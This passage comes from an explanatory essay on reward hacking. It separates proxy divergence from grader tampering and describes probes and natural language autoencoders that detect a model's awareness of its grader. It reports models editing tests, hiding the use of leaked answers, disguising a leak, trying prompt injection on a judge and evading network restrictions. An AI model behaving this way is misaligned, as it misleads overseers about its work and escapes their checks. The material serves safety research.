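| Kimi K2.5, trained to hack | 15 points | 13% |

The gpt-oss-120b hacker had by far the largest gap but tampered no more often than its unmodified version, while a model with a much smaller gap tampered in 13% of cases. The gpt-oss-120b hacker still cheated. It passed the contradictory test 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the unmodified model, mainly by writing a special case into its solution. That exploits an intact test, so it is proxy divergence. The low rate of test editing also suggests that the belief finetuning weakened the habit this model had learned from Redwood, a kind of side effect the researchers warn about.

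A developer therefore can't use the grader gap to decide whether to repair the grader or lock it. The gap is more useful for interpreting the other two interventions. If the prompt or files show a policy with a large gap that the grader has changed, its behavior may change before retraining has any effect. To test the effect of the new rewards alone, developers would have to change the grader without giving the policy any sign of the change.

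## Looking inside the model for representations of the grader

Højmark and colleagues inferred reward-seeking from how retrained copies of a model behaved. Anyone with a model's parameters can also look more directly for a representation of the grader, by recording the model's activations while it works and checking whether they contain information about being graded. This tests for grader awareness, which a model can have without mentioning a grader in its answer or written reasoning.

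That information may have nothing to do with a reward hack. To attribute a hack to it, investigators have to establish four things, each harder than the last:

1. *Decodable.* An outside tool can read information about the grader from the activations.
2. *Used.* Changing that information inside the model changes what the model does.
3. *Used to exploit.* The resulting behavior raises the score without improving the work.
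4. *Used to tamper.* The behavior raises the score by altering the grader, its inputs or its records.

The first is weak evidence by itself. A language model has to encode a lot about a text to predict how it continues, so a model that has just read a test file will contain information about tests regardless of what it does next.

### Building a probe from matched prompts

The simplest tool compares the model's activations on two prompts that differ mainly in whether they mention grading. Anthropic built such probes for its June 2026 system card (the safety and capability report that accompanies a release) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The control prompt was "The Assistant is writing code:", and five other prompts inserted a phrase before the colon. One added only that the Assistant was in a training episode. Others added that a grader would assess the code's correctness or style,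 or that the Assistant was using a style that exploited a language-model judge.

The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record its activations at the final colon, by which point it has processed the whole sentence.
2. Subtract the control's activations from the other prompt's. Whatever the prompts share, such as the coding, largely cancels, and the remainder is a direction v.
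3. Record the activations h at tokens sampled from real transcripts, and subtract the average h̄ of all the sampled activations.
4. Measure how closely each result points along v, using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{(h-\bar h)\cdot v}{\|h-\bar h\|\,\|v\|}$$

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, v is (2, 0) and the average activation is (5, 5). A token at (8, 9) differs from the average by (3, 4), so it scores 3/5, or 0.6. Without step 3, it would score 0.66 and a token at the average would score 0.71, so it would rank below the average token even though it is further than average in the direction of v.

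The subtraction in step 2 removes only what the two prompts have in common. All five of Anthropic's prompts mention training and are longer than the control, so v could partly encode training, or just a more detailed sentence. The prompt that mentions training but not grading helps test this. If its direction picked out the same transcripts as the others, grading would not be needed to explain the result.

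Even well-matched prompts can produce a direction with an unwanted meaning. To measure *evaluation awareness*, a model's belief that someone is testing it, Anthropic contrasted an assistant "undergoing testing" with one having a conversation. Other researchers found that the resulting direction may also affect how friendly and conversational the model is, and Anthropic's experiments supported this.

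Anthropic also ran probes for reward hacking and other concerns on every transcript during most of Mythos 5's post-training. It never used the scores as a training signal. Doing so could have rewarded the model for evading the probes.

### Turning activations into text

A probe finds only the concept that someone put into the prompts. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, instead writes a description of whatever an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives a single activation h and writes a short text z about it. The second, the *reconstructor*, receives only that text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimizes the average squared error:

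$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

Here AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't recover it, so training favors informative descriptions. The reported score is the share of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

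This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Reconstruction is itself a proxy for explanation, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers avoided this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and penalizing drift during later training.

The finished descriptions still contain *confabulations*, or invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many of the descriptions' claims against the original texts. Claims about broad themes were more often right than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several tokens was more likely to be true. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

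These checks cover only claims about the input text. They can't verify a description of the model's opinion of its grader, because there is no original to compare it with. The researchers therefore tested whether NLA measurements of evaluation awareness changed as expected. The measurements were higher on tests than in ordinary use, and they tended to fall when the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic. These results support comparing measurements between conditions, but they don't show that a reading of 20% corresponds to a 20% belief.

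### Grader awareness in Claude's training

For the June system card, Anthropic applied both tools to transcripts from coding environments used in training. It studied a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the released model in ways that could significantly change the results.

For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's own text, ran the NLA on them, and checked the descriptions for references to a grader. A Claude model then reviewed the flagged descriptions, along with the nearby text and a summary of the task, to decide whether the model being studied showed unstated awareness of a grader and, if so, which kind. The researchers called it *nominal awareness* if the description only mentioned that a grader exists, and *exploitative awareness* if it discussed how the grader would interpret the model's actions.

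"Exploitative" is a broad label. A programmer who carefully explains a change for a reviewer is also considering how someone will interpret the work, so the label doesn't show that the model exploited anything.

Sampling also limits what the procedure can find. If a fraction q of a transcript's tokens carry readable awareness, and a single flagged token is enough, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰. That is 92% when q is 5% but 39% when q is 1%, so a brief thought about the grader in a long transcript will often be missed. False alarms accumulate in the same way. If the first check wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of transcripts that contained no awareness, and the second review would have to remove them.

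Anthropic had already sorted the environments by the risk that a model would exploit a model-based grader to get more reward. Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Most of the awareness was nominal, and the model almost never put it into words.

In the high-risk environments, awareness also grew over training, with nominal awareness rising more than exploitative awareness. A separate monitor searched the model's written reasoning for guidelines or instructions that the task didn't contain. It also flagged more episodes as training went on, though far fewer than the NLA did. Anthropic is not confident that the final Mythos 5 developed in the same way.

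The probes agreed with the NLA. Their scores were higher in the high-risk environments and, within those, higher on the transcripts that the NLA procedure classified as aware. This makes it less likely that the NLA invented the graders. But both tools read activations from the same 50 tokens, so they could share a mistake, for example if these environments produce activations similar to those for text about training. They also agreed less well elsewhere in the card, where Anthropic measured evaluation awareness with probes, NLAs and direct questions and found positive but small correlations between the methods.

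Anthropic could not measure grader awareness with a third tool, the *sparse autoencoder*. This tool breaks an activation into a few features from a fixed, learned dictionary, and researchers then have to interpret those features. Anthropic suggests that its dictionaries lacked the relevant features or that its method of interpreting them was inadequate, perhaps because the concept combines several simpler ones.

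Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar in a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders found features for single biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model. An NLA did surface that idea, but only when trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint. One trained on a later layer surfaced the individual biases but never the reward model. So a tool's failure to find a representation is weak evidence that the model lacks one.

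### Newer measurements

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes an expense audit in which one receipt broke two overlapping rules, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, the model planned to include both and note the overlap. The NLA's descriptions at those tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", though neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. Anthropic found this example by searching transcripts that its monitors had already flagged, mostly from an early snapshot of the model, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

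Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 measures how often the model expresses awareness of a grader in its own text. A Claude model read training transcripts and counted a reference to a grader only if the prompt had not described the grading. Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its long agentic coding episodes from the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate then stayed fairly constant.

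This differs from the growth in the June card, but the two results are compatible. They come from different models, and one measures what the model wrote while the other mainly measures its activations. The September analysis also separated long episodes from short ones. Awareness differs so much between them that an overall rate can change just because episodes get longer or shorter.

### Whether the model uses the information

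Researchers can test whether a representation affects behavior by *steering* the model, which means adding or subtracting a direction in its activations as it runs. If suppressing the direction for grader awareness doesn't change the model's behavior, the model probably wasn't using that information.

Anthropic suppressed three such directions, one at a time, on a random sample of tasks from the high-risk environments. They came from prompts in which the Assistant expected grading, was exploiting its judge, or was using a style that exploited its judge. As a control, the researchers used the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. They kept the steering weak enough that the output did not noticeably deteriorate, and counted three habits in how the model presented its code:

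- calling minor decisions judgment calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- announcing that it was following the user's instructions

Suppressing grader awareness made these habits less common. It also lowered the reward the model earned for its behavior in these environments, and the most specifically targeted direction lowered it the most. The code and the approach to each problem seemed to change much less than the presentation, though Anthropic did not measure this.

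The experiment is good evidence that the representations affect behavior, but it is less clear that they do so as beliefs about a grader. The direction built from the prompt about an exploitative style may partly encode the style itself, so subtracting it could remove the habits directly. This explanation is less likely for the other two prompts, which don't mention style.

Grader awareness was also not the only cause of the habits. It was low in transcripts of Anthropic staff coding with the model. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common and the reward fell, but measured awareness declined only modestly, so other features of the training prompts must have contributed.

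Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a more specific piece of information. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt described a reward for even ones, as in the test where o3 answered 4. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then took the NLA's description of a token at the end of the reward rule and replaced "reward" with "penalty". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one resulting activation from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at that single token.

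The edit increased odd answers more than a random direction did, and every answer was still a number. Because the edit changed only whether even numbers earned a reward or a penalty, it probably worked by changing how the model represented the rule. This is the clearest evidence here that a model used a representation of reward. But the prompt stated the rule outright, and the researchers note that the behavior was sensitive to the wording.

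The timing of a representation also matters. In another of their tests, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 as though the tool had returned it. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception at the token where the model gave the answer, but not before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but not planned to deceive. Similarly, a thought about the grader that appears only after the model has edited a test can't have caused the edit.

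### A direction that mixed two questions

Steering can change a model's behavior even when researchers have misunderstood the direction they are using. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a 2026 study posted on LessWrong, is an example. The researchers ran Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that a script would verify the answer, and the other said that a human would evaluate it. The researchers averaged the differences in activations between the two prompts in each pair and added the result at one layer of the model.

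Steering toward the script made the model more willing to kill or to leak secrets in simulated workplace scenarios, and more likely to give answers it knew were false. Steering toward the human mostly had the opposite effect, and also made the model more willing to give a better answer that would score lower under a flawed grading rule. But steering toward the human increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass only by cheating.

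It is tempting to read this as the effect of grader awareness, but both prompts in each pair mention a grader. If g stands for the information that a grader exists, s for a script and p for a person, the subtraction gives

$$(g + s) - (g + p) = s - p$$

and g disappears. In later tests, the researchers compared each statement with a prompt that had no statement at all. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which suggests that they share a large component for being graded, exactly the part that the original subtraction removes.

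A reader of the study then pointed out that the prompts also vary what the grader rewards, because a script checks whether an answer is correct while a person judges its overall quality. The reader wrote prompts for all four combinations of grader (machine or human) and criterion (correctness or quality), and built a separate direction for each distinction. The original direction had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the correctness-versus-quality direction, 0.66 with the machine-versus-human direction, and 0.00 with a direction for merely mentioning grading. The machine-versus-human similarity was still 0.54 when the prompts said that nobody would judge the answer.

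The reader next removed the overlap between the two parts and steered with each one separately. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for steering toward the human or quality end, and the second is for steering toward the machine or correctness end:

| Direction | Kills in the simulation | Leaks secrets | Reward-hacking measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54%, 88% | 72%, 88% | 13, 23 |
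| Machine versus human only | 72%, 72% | 72%, 72% | 12, 23 |
| Correctness versus quality only | 56%, 78% | 50%, 92% | 18, 15 |
| Random | 66%, 72% | 78%, 62% | 18, 17 |

The harmful actions varied with what the grader rewarded, and the reward hacking varied with who did the grading, so the single "automated grading" direction had combined two effects with different sources. The broad pattern is more trustworthy than any one figure, because the reader described the work as rushed, and at three times this strength even the random direction moved the rates of harmful action by tens of percentage points. In the discussion, one of the original researchers guessed that the effects came from personas the model unknowingly adopts in different contexts and had nothing to do with grader awareness.

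The same arithmetic could be used to build a probe for tampering. Both prompts would mention a grader and an undeserved score, but one would have the Assistant write what the judge likes, and the other would have it edit the judge's verdict. The grader and the cheating would then largely cancel, leaving the difference between exploiting a proxy and manipulating a measurement. None of these studies built such a probe, and it would need the same checks against alternative meanings as the Qwen direction.

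### From awareness to a cause

A model can be aware of a grader whether its reward hack comes from a flawed proxy or from manipulated measurement, as shown when Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary and o3 replaced the evaluator. A probe for "there is a grader" could therefore give the same score in both cases.

Some evidence supports the third step, in which the model uses the information to exploit the grader. When Anthropic suppressed grader awareness, the model lost reward along with habits that Anthropic considers superficial and not obviously desirable. The model had apparently been earning credit for something other than better work. This looks like proxy divergence, because the habits appeared in text meant for the judge to read and nothing indicates that the model altered the judge or its records. An independent measure of work quality would strengthen this case.

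Individual transcripts are more vivid but weaker evidence. In one from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the user told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros. The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of the script. The NLA described this variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The researchers did not suppress the representation of misleading a grader to see whether the variable would disappear, so the transcript doesn't establish that the representation caused the model to add it.

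No experiment here tests the fourth step. Doing so would require steering a model in an environment with an exposed grader and recording three scores for each piece of work. Suppose that without steering, manipulation adds 0.22 to the average score and proxy divergence adds 0.15, as in the earlier example of 100 coding tasks. If suppressing grader awareness reduced manipulation's contribution to 0.05 and left proxy divergence's unchanged, the model would have been using the information mainly to tamper. If only proxy divergence's contribution fell, the model would have been using the information to exploit weak tests. For either conclusion to hold, steering along random directions at the same strength would have to leave both contributions roughly unchanged.

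Grader awareness is also too common to identify hacks by itself. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 obtained reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes in a large family of agentic coding environments. Here cheating meant getting answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. If half of all episodes in these environments involved grader awareness, only about one aware episode in 800 would contain a successful cheat, even if every successful cheat involved awareness.

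Models can also behave well while representing a grader. In a simulated conversation spanning many months, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 supported a user who had become dependent on it. It declined to make the user's major decisions and kept encouraging contact with friends, family and a therapist. The NLA still described the exchange as a scored exercise.

A lack of awareness doesn't rule out tampering either. The evolved program that deleted its target files had no model of a grader, and reinforcement learning can instill the same kind of habit. A negative result could also mean that the representation was present at tokens or in a layer that nobody examined.

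## Cases in which the tests disagree or cannot decide

Investigators can run all of these tests on a reward hack and still disagree about its cause. They may lack a fact that further measurement can supply, such as whether the agent would have succeeded without a leaked answer. Or they may know everything that happened but not have decided what counts as the grader or what the designers wanted, which further measurement can't settle.

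### Output that overwhelms a judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated smartphone, with tasks such as replying to an email or finding the contact a user meets most often. Its grader checks each action that changes something on the phone against a correct solution. Details such as which email the agent answered must match exactly, while a language-model judge decides whether free text has the right meaning.

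When the researchers used this grader as the reward in reinforcement learning, an agent learned to exploit it on search tasks, where only the final message to the user counts. The agent filled these messages with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. The judge accepted one of them even though it contained no meaningful information.

Clean regrading should reproduce this pass, because the judge's parameters, instructions and input are unchanged. File hashes and logs would show no interference. A person, or a held-out judge that resists the trick, would reject the message. By the definitions so far, this is proxy divergence, because the judge ran as built and gave the wrong answer.

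Someone could object that the judge was no longer intact because it had stopped judging. The disagreement is about what makes a grader intact. A grader could count as intact if nobody has changed its code and data, or only while it still compares the message with the correct answer.

Suppose an agent passes 90 of 100 search tasks, 30 with correct answers and 60 with messages that contain code strings. The judge rejects those 60 messages when the strings are removed. If the boundary is set at the grader's code, the clean score is 0.90 and the error of 0.60 is all proxy divergence. The same error is all manipulation if the boundary is set at proper functioning, because the clean score is then 0.30.

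The functional boundary needs a further rule, because every mistake is in some sense a failure to function. Without one, a weak verifier that gives a medical answer too much credit would also count as manipulated. One possible rule is to ask whether the verdict still depends on the answer. Investigators could test this by attaching the same code string to correct, wrong and empty messages. If the judge accepts them all, its verdict no longer depends on the answer. The string has only made the judge more lenient if it still rejects answers that aren't at least nearly right. The result would help, but investigators would still have to choose a boundary.

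Froger and colleagues stopped the exploit in later training by adding a check on the style of the messages. This repair fits the boundary at the code, because it changed what earned reward and there was no file to protect. Their usual validation might not have revealed the problem. The grader's verdicts matched human labels on 98% of 450 runs, but these runs came from agents built on various models, so the figure doesn't measure how often the grader errs when an agent has learned to exploit it.

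The same question can arise with timers. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a task in which the model had to speed up the training of a language model. Claude found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved all the relevant computation there, so the timed part only had to look up the result. The timer still measured that part accurately. If manipulation requires changing the measurement code, this is proxy divergence, and the remedy is to time the whole program. But it counts as manipulation if the test is whether the measurement still works properly, because the timer no longer measured the training.

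Clean regrading can also detect a gap when nobody has altered anything. In another example from the card, the model optimized a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, rerunning identical code and hoping for a lucky measurement. Its notes gave the typical time as about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. Regrading would probably give a time close to 7.58, and repeated timings would establish the program's real speed. But all the readings were genuine, so whether the model manipulated the record depends on whether the definition of manipulation includes choosing a flattering reading to report.

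### Changing the person who gives the rating

Reward hacks that involve human raters are harder to classify than those that involve judges or timers, because people can also change their minds for good reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the usual mathematical model of an agent so that the agent's actions can change how a person evaluates outcomes.

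In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. If it does, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. By his original judgment, each showing is worth −100. By his new judgment, each is worth 100. The value of three showings depends on which judgment counts:

| Judgment used | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original judgment throughout | −100 − 100 − 100 | −300 |
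| Bob's judgment at the time of each choice | −100 + 100 + 100 | 100 |
| Bob's final judgment throughout | 100 + 100 + 100 | 300 |

Suppose the developers record Bob's final judgment, so the observed score is 300. If the original Bob is the intact grader, the clean score is −300 and manipulation has raised the score by 600. If Bob's conversion is a legitimate change of mind, the clean score is 300 and there is no manipulation.

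The tests conflict in the same way. Bob gives the same high rating when the developers ask him again, but someone who has Bob's original views and has never used the system gives a low one. The developers can learn from a log what the system showed Bob, but not whether showing it was interference.

Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no single policy is best by every judgment the person could come to hold. We may not be able to tell from the numbers alone which judgment should count, because the same numbers can also describe influence that seems desirable. If the system had shown Bob mathematics lessons that he hated at first and came to love, the totals would be the same, but few people would call his later ratings corrupted.

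Each of these general rules for choosing which judgment counts has a drawback. Always using the person's original judgment may lead the system to entrench views that the person would have good reason to abandon, while always using the final judgment makes any influence acceptable if it wins the person over. Developers could instead use the judgment the person would have reached without the system, but then a tutor or therapy chatbot would get no credit for improving that judgment. The most cautious rule is to accept a policy only if it rates at least as highly as doing nothing under every possible judgment. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that standard.

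Kumar and colleagues choose the earlier judgment. In their example of a personal assistant, the true reward follows the user's idealized preferences before any manipulation. But to apply this rule to Bob, an investigator would first have to decide whether the system had manipulated him.

Some of the doubt may still be about facts. Kumar and colleagues note that someone with inaccurate news sources may approve of an outcome that they would reject if they were better informed. Investigators can correct false beliefs that the system gave the rater and then ask for a new rating. If the rating falls, misinformation had inflated it. If the rater knows the facts and still likes the outcome, someone has to decide whose judgment counts.

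An assistant can influence a user without persuasion. Kumar and colleagues also imagine an assistant that increases the magnification of a user's screen, which makes parts of a feedback survey harder to notice. In this case, investigators can repeat the survey at normal magnification.

Ordinary training on human preferences has a milder form of this problem. Carroll and colleagues liken such training to using the final judgment, because raters choose between answers after reading them, when flattery or an authoritative tone may already have affected their view. Classifying flattery as proxy divergence, as the earlier table of hacks did, therefore assumes that flattery leaves the rater's judgment intact.

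### Using leaked answers

Sometimes the grader is intact and the work is good, but the score is weak evidence of the agent's ability. Anthropic's June 2026 system card describes a run in which Claude Mythos 5 worked in a code repository. The repository's Git history, the record of earlier versions, contained the finished reference solution, and nothing in the task prohibited consulting it. The model recognized that the task was graded, used the reference and presented its choice as ordinary engineering. Its final report mentioned neither the reference nor the history.

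According to a natural language autoencoder's description, the model's reasoning had to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader. Such descriptions can contain invented details, and even an accurate one doesn't show that the idea guided the model's actions.

An early version of Mythos Preview was instructed not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing that it had seen the answer, and widened its confidence interval so that the estimate would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Its activations showed no sign of wrongdoing while it wrote the search, which suggests the leak was an accident, but features associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared.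 Anthropic did not observe this kind of cover-up in the final version.

Clean regrading would not change the score for either result. A held-out evaluator that checked only the result would also approve it, because the answer is right. If the intended value is the quality of the result, the score identity shows no error. The error lies in using the score to infer what the model could do without the leak.

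Investigators can measure how much a leaked answer helps by removing it and repeating the task. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time with the Git history and 30% without it, access to the answer adds 50 percentage points. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the designers meant to allow. A company that wants working code may be happy for an agent to consult old versions, but someone testing the agent's programming ability is not. The database instructions made clear in advance what was allowed, but nothing in the Git task did. In both cases, the agent's report is at fault if it conceals the source.

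A leak can also make the work worse than its score. In a forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the grader's test set and used it to train its forecasting model. Such a model may fit the test data well but predict new data poorly. That would be proxy divergence, which fresh test data could reveal.

Benchmarks have to set a rule for unclear cases, and the rule affects the score. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) asks agents questions about an archive of scanned financial records. It counted 13 passing attempts as failures because the agents found their figures outside the archive, for example in a statute or in the benchmark's own material. In four passing attempts by the model Grok, the figures didn't appear in any of its tools' output. These still counted as passes because the grader checks only the number.

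### Right answers reached by invalid methods

An agent can also get the right answer with neither a leak nor the ability the question was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this *solution hacking* in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. Examples include guessing a formula, generalizing from a few cases and using a numerical search where the question calls for a derivation. A method counts as a hack only if it replaces an essential step, bypasses the intended ability and leaves the answer without independent support, so differing from the reference solution isn't enough.

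Solution hacking rises from an estimated 2.2% on common mathematics problems to 28.3% on Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic benchmark. Across frontier models, it accounts for an estimated 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers that graders mark correct.

Excluding flagged answers can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of questions correctly and Kimi-K3 answered 46.9%. The researchers' detector, a panel of language models, flagged 21% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 11% of Kimi-K3's. Without those answers, GPT-5.5 scores 38.0% and Kimi-K3 scores 41.7%.

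The detector is a weak basis for judging any single solution. When experts labeled 300 solutions, they called 35.2% of them hacks. The detector flagged 32.4% but caught only 61% of the hacks the experts identified, so about a third of its flags fell on solutions the experts did not consider hacks. Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds, but if a model rarely hacks, most of its flagged solutions could be false alarms. The expert labels are uncertain too, because only one expert judged each solution.

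Even a perfect detector would not settle some disagreements. One question asks which six consecutive primes multiply to a given 32-digit number. A model estimated the number's sixth root, about 200,162, then tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model searched instead of using the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves the answer is right, and their objection holds only if the question was meant to test the derivation.

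Regrading the answer gives the same score, and a log shows no interference. A judge that reads the whole solution may reject it, but only if the judge's standard includes the method. The score is correct for someone who just needs the six primes, but it is a flawed proxy for someone measuring mathematical reasoning.

Instructions against shortcuts can reduce hacking, but they can also reduce sound answers. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the strongest such instruction lowered the share of correct answers obtained by shortcuts from 9.4% to 2.1%, but it also lowered the share that were correct and not hacked from 41.2% to 35.2%. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the share of questions left unanswered rose from 0% to 27.3%.

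### Tampering that made no difference

An agent may edit a test and also write a correct program, or it may try to tamper and fail. In both cases, clean regrading reproduces the recorded score even though the log shows interference. These results are compatible because only clean regrading measures whether the interference changed the score.

Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent can corrupt its feedback during training and still perform well, for instance if the corrupted feedback is irrelevant to learning the task.

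Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain attempted tampering. In eight of them the agent also solves the problem, in nine the tampering fails, and in three it turns a fail into a pass. The rate of attempted tampering is 2%, but tampering raises the pass rate by only 0.3 percentage points. A developer needs the 0.3-point figure to judge how far to trust the benchmark and the 2% rate to judge how far to trust the agent.

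Attempts can be much more common than successes. In *OWE-Bench*, no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. During training, Mythos Preview sometimes circumvented network restrictions to download data that shortened its task. Anthropic found attempts in about 0.05% of episodes and successes in about 0.01%.

An early version of the same model also tried to influence a language-model judge that had rejected its code several times, partly for valid reasons and partly because of a software error. It attempted a *prompt injection*, which places instructions in material that another model will read, and called it that in its reasoning. Anthropic thought this attempt was very unlikely to fool most language models, and saw fewer than ten such cases in early internal use.

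The injection probably had no effect, but the model's reasoning shows what it was trying to do. In the Gaia2 exploit, the strings did defeat the judge, but the reasoning published with the example was about counting calendar events and didn't mention a judge. Someone who defines tampering by intention would count only the injection, while someone who defines it by effect might count only the strings.

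### Both causes at once

When a grader is both exposed and badly designed, clean regrading recovers only part of the error. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, converted 180 tasks from two coding benchmarks to SplitBench. SplitBench runs submitted code in one environment and compares the outputs with the expected answers in a second environment that the code can't reach.

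The researchers instructed an AI agent to attack the original graders, and 71 of its 96 completed attempts passed without solving the task. When the researchers regraded the same files, SplitBench rejected 55 of the 71, mostly because those attempts relied on interference that SplitBench prevents. The other 16 passed again, through weak tests or publicly available answers. These proportions may not be typical, because the attacking model's safeguards intervened in another 264 attempts.

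The agent then attacked SplitBench itself. None of the 307 completed attempts exploited a flaw in the system, but 64 passed without solving the task, 47 of them because the original tests were too weak. Securing the grader thus left weak tests as the main opportunity for cheating. The agent exploited them twice as often when it could read the grading code (20% of completed attempts) as when it couldn't (10%).

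Three of the passes are hard to classify. A small program in the untrusted environment runs the submitted code and reports its outputs to the trusted grader. In these three cases, the submission used its access to that program to supply acceptable outputs without doing the required work. This is manipulation if the reporting program counts as part of the grader. Houlamy and colleagues instead treat the program as untrusted and conclude that only stricter acceptance conditions can reject such submissions, which would make the problem proxy divergence.

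These attacks show that fixing one problem can reveal another, but retraining after the fix can also make the second problem worse. In the earlier report-writing example, the policy overwrote its score to 1.0, but the report's clean score was 0.1. If the report is worth nothing, manipulation accounts for 0.9 of the error and proxy divergence for 0.1. Suppose the developers lock the grader and retrain, and the policy learns to pad its reports. A padded report scores 0.9. If it is worth 0.5, manipulation has fallen to zero but proxy divergence has risen to 0.4, even though the grader still scores reports the same way.

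The reverse can happen too. If the policy first pads its reports and the developers penalize padding without locking the grader, the policy may learn to overwrite its score. Developers therefore have to measure both terms again after each repair and each round of training.

### No trustworthy estimate of intended value

Sometimes nobody can reliably judge how good the work is. Clean regrading still measures manipulation in these cases, but the proxy divergence, the second term of the score identity, is unknown.

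Using several gold evaluators may not resolve this. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which describes a method for building benchmarks for AI agents, a grader from a different model family ranked the agents in the same order as the original grader but scored them about 11.5 points higher. If the clean score is 70 out of 100 and two gold evaluators that differ by this amount score the work 55 and 66.5, proxy divergence is 15 points by the first evaluator and 3.5 by the second. The original grader was fairly consistent when the researchers ran it again, but that doesn't establish which grader's scores are at the right level.

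AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, checked the answer keys for *TreasuryQA Bench*, and Claude Opus 5.5 also scored highest on it. If it missed an error in a key because it made the same mistake itself, its wrong answer would count as correct. One question can also be read in a second way that the key marks as wrong, but accepting that reading would not change any model's rank.

In other cases, the true value can be observed, but observing it is expensive. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and subtly alters the function that computes its profit. The firm could check by selling all its assets. If it expected $1 million and got only $10, the accounts were wrong. Selling everything regularly would cost too much, but the firm could sell a random sample of its assets and estimate the total from that. No similar sample would show which of Bob's judgments is right.

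Investigators can still report proxy divergence as a range. If the clean score is 0.70 and experts agree only that the intended value lies between 0.40 and 0.60, proxy divergence is between 0.10 and 0.30. That range would establish that the grader is flawed, but not how much a better one would help.

### The cases compared

The last column of this table shows whether another measurement could settle the doubt about a case or whether the answer depends on a definition. The test results listed are expected results, since nobody has run all three tests on every case.

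| Case | Clean regrading | File checks and logs | Held-out evaluators | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code strings overwhelm a judge | Same high score | No interference | Low, if they resist the trick | **Definition:** whether an overwhelmed judge is still intact |
| An agent reports its luckiest timing | Slightly worse result | Many repeated runs | Close to the typical time | **Measurement** for the real speed; **definition** for whether selection is manipulation |
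| A rater gains false beliefs | Same high rating from the same rater | Misleading messages | Low from informed raters | **Measurement:** correct the facts and ask again |
| A rater's preferences change | Same high rating from the same rater | Record of the influence | Low from raters with the original preferences | **Definition:** whose judgment counts |
| An agent uses a leaked answer | Same high score | Access to the answer, if logged | High, because the result is right | **Measurement** for ability without the leak; **definition** for whether access was allowed |
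| A right answer comes from an invalid method | Same high score | No interference | High for the answer, low for the method | **Definition:** whether the task requires the method |
| An agent tampers but also solves the task | Same high score | Interference | High | **Definition:** whether tampering means the act or its effect |
| An agent's tampering fails | Same score | Attempted interference | Depends on the work | **Definition:** whether tampering means the act or its effect |
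| Both causes inflate the score | Lower score, but still too high | Interference | Lower still | **Measurement:** observed, clean and intended scores for each task |
| No trustworthy intended value exists | Measures manipulation only | Work as usual | Disagree about the level | **Measurement** if someone can check real outcomes; otherwise **definition** of good work |
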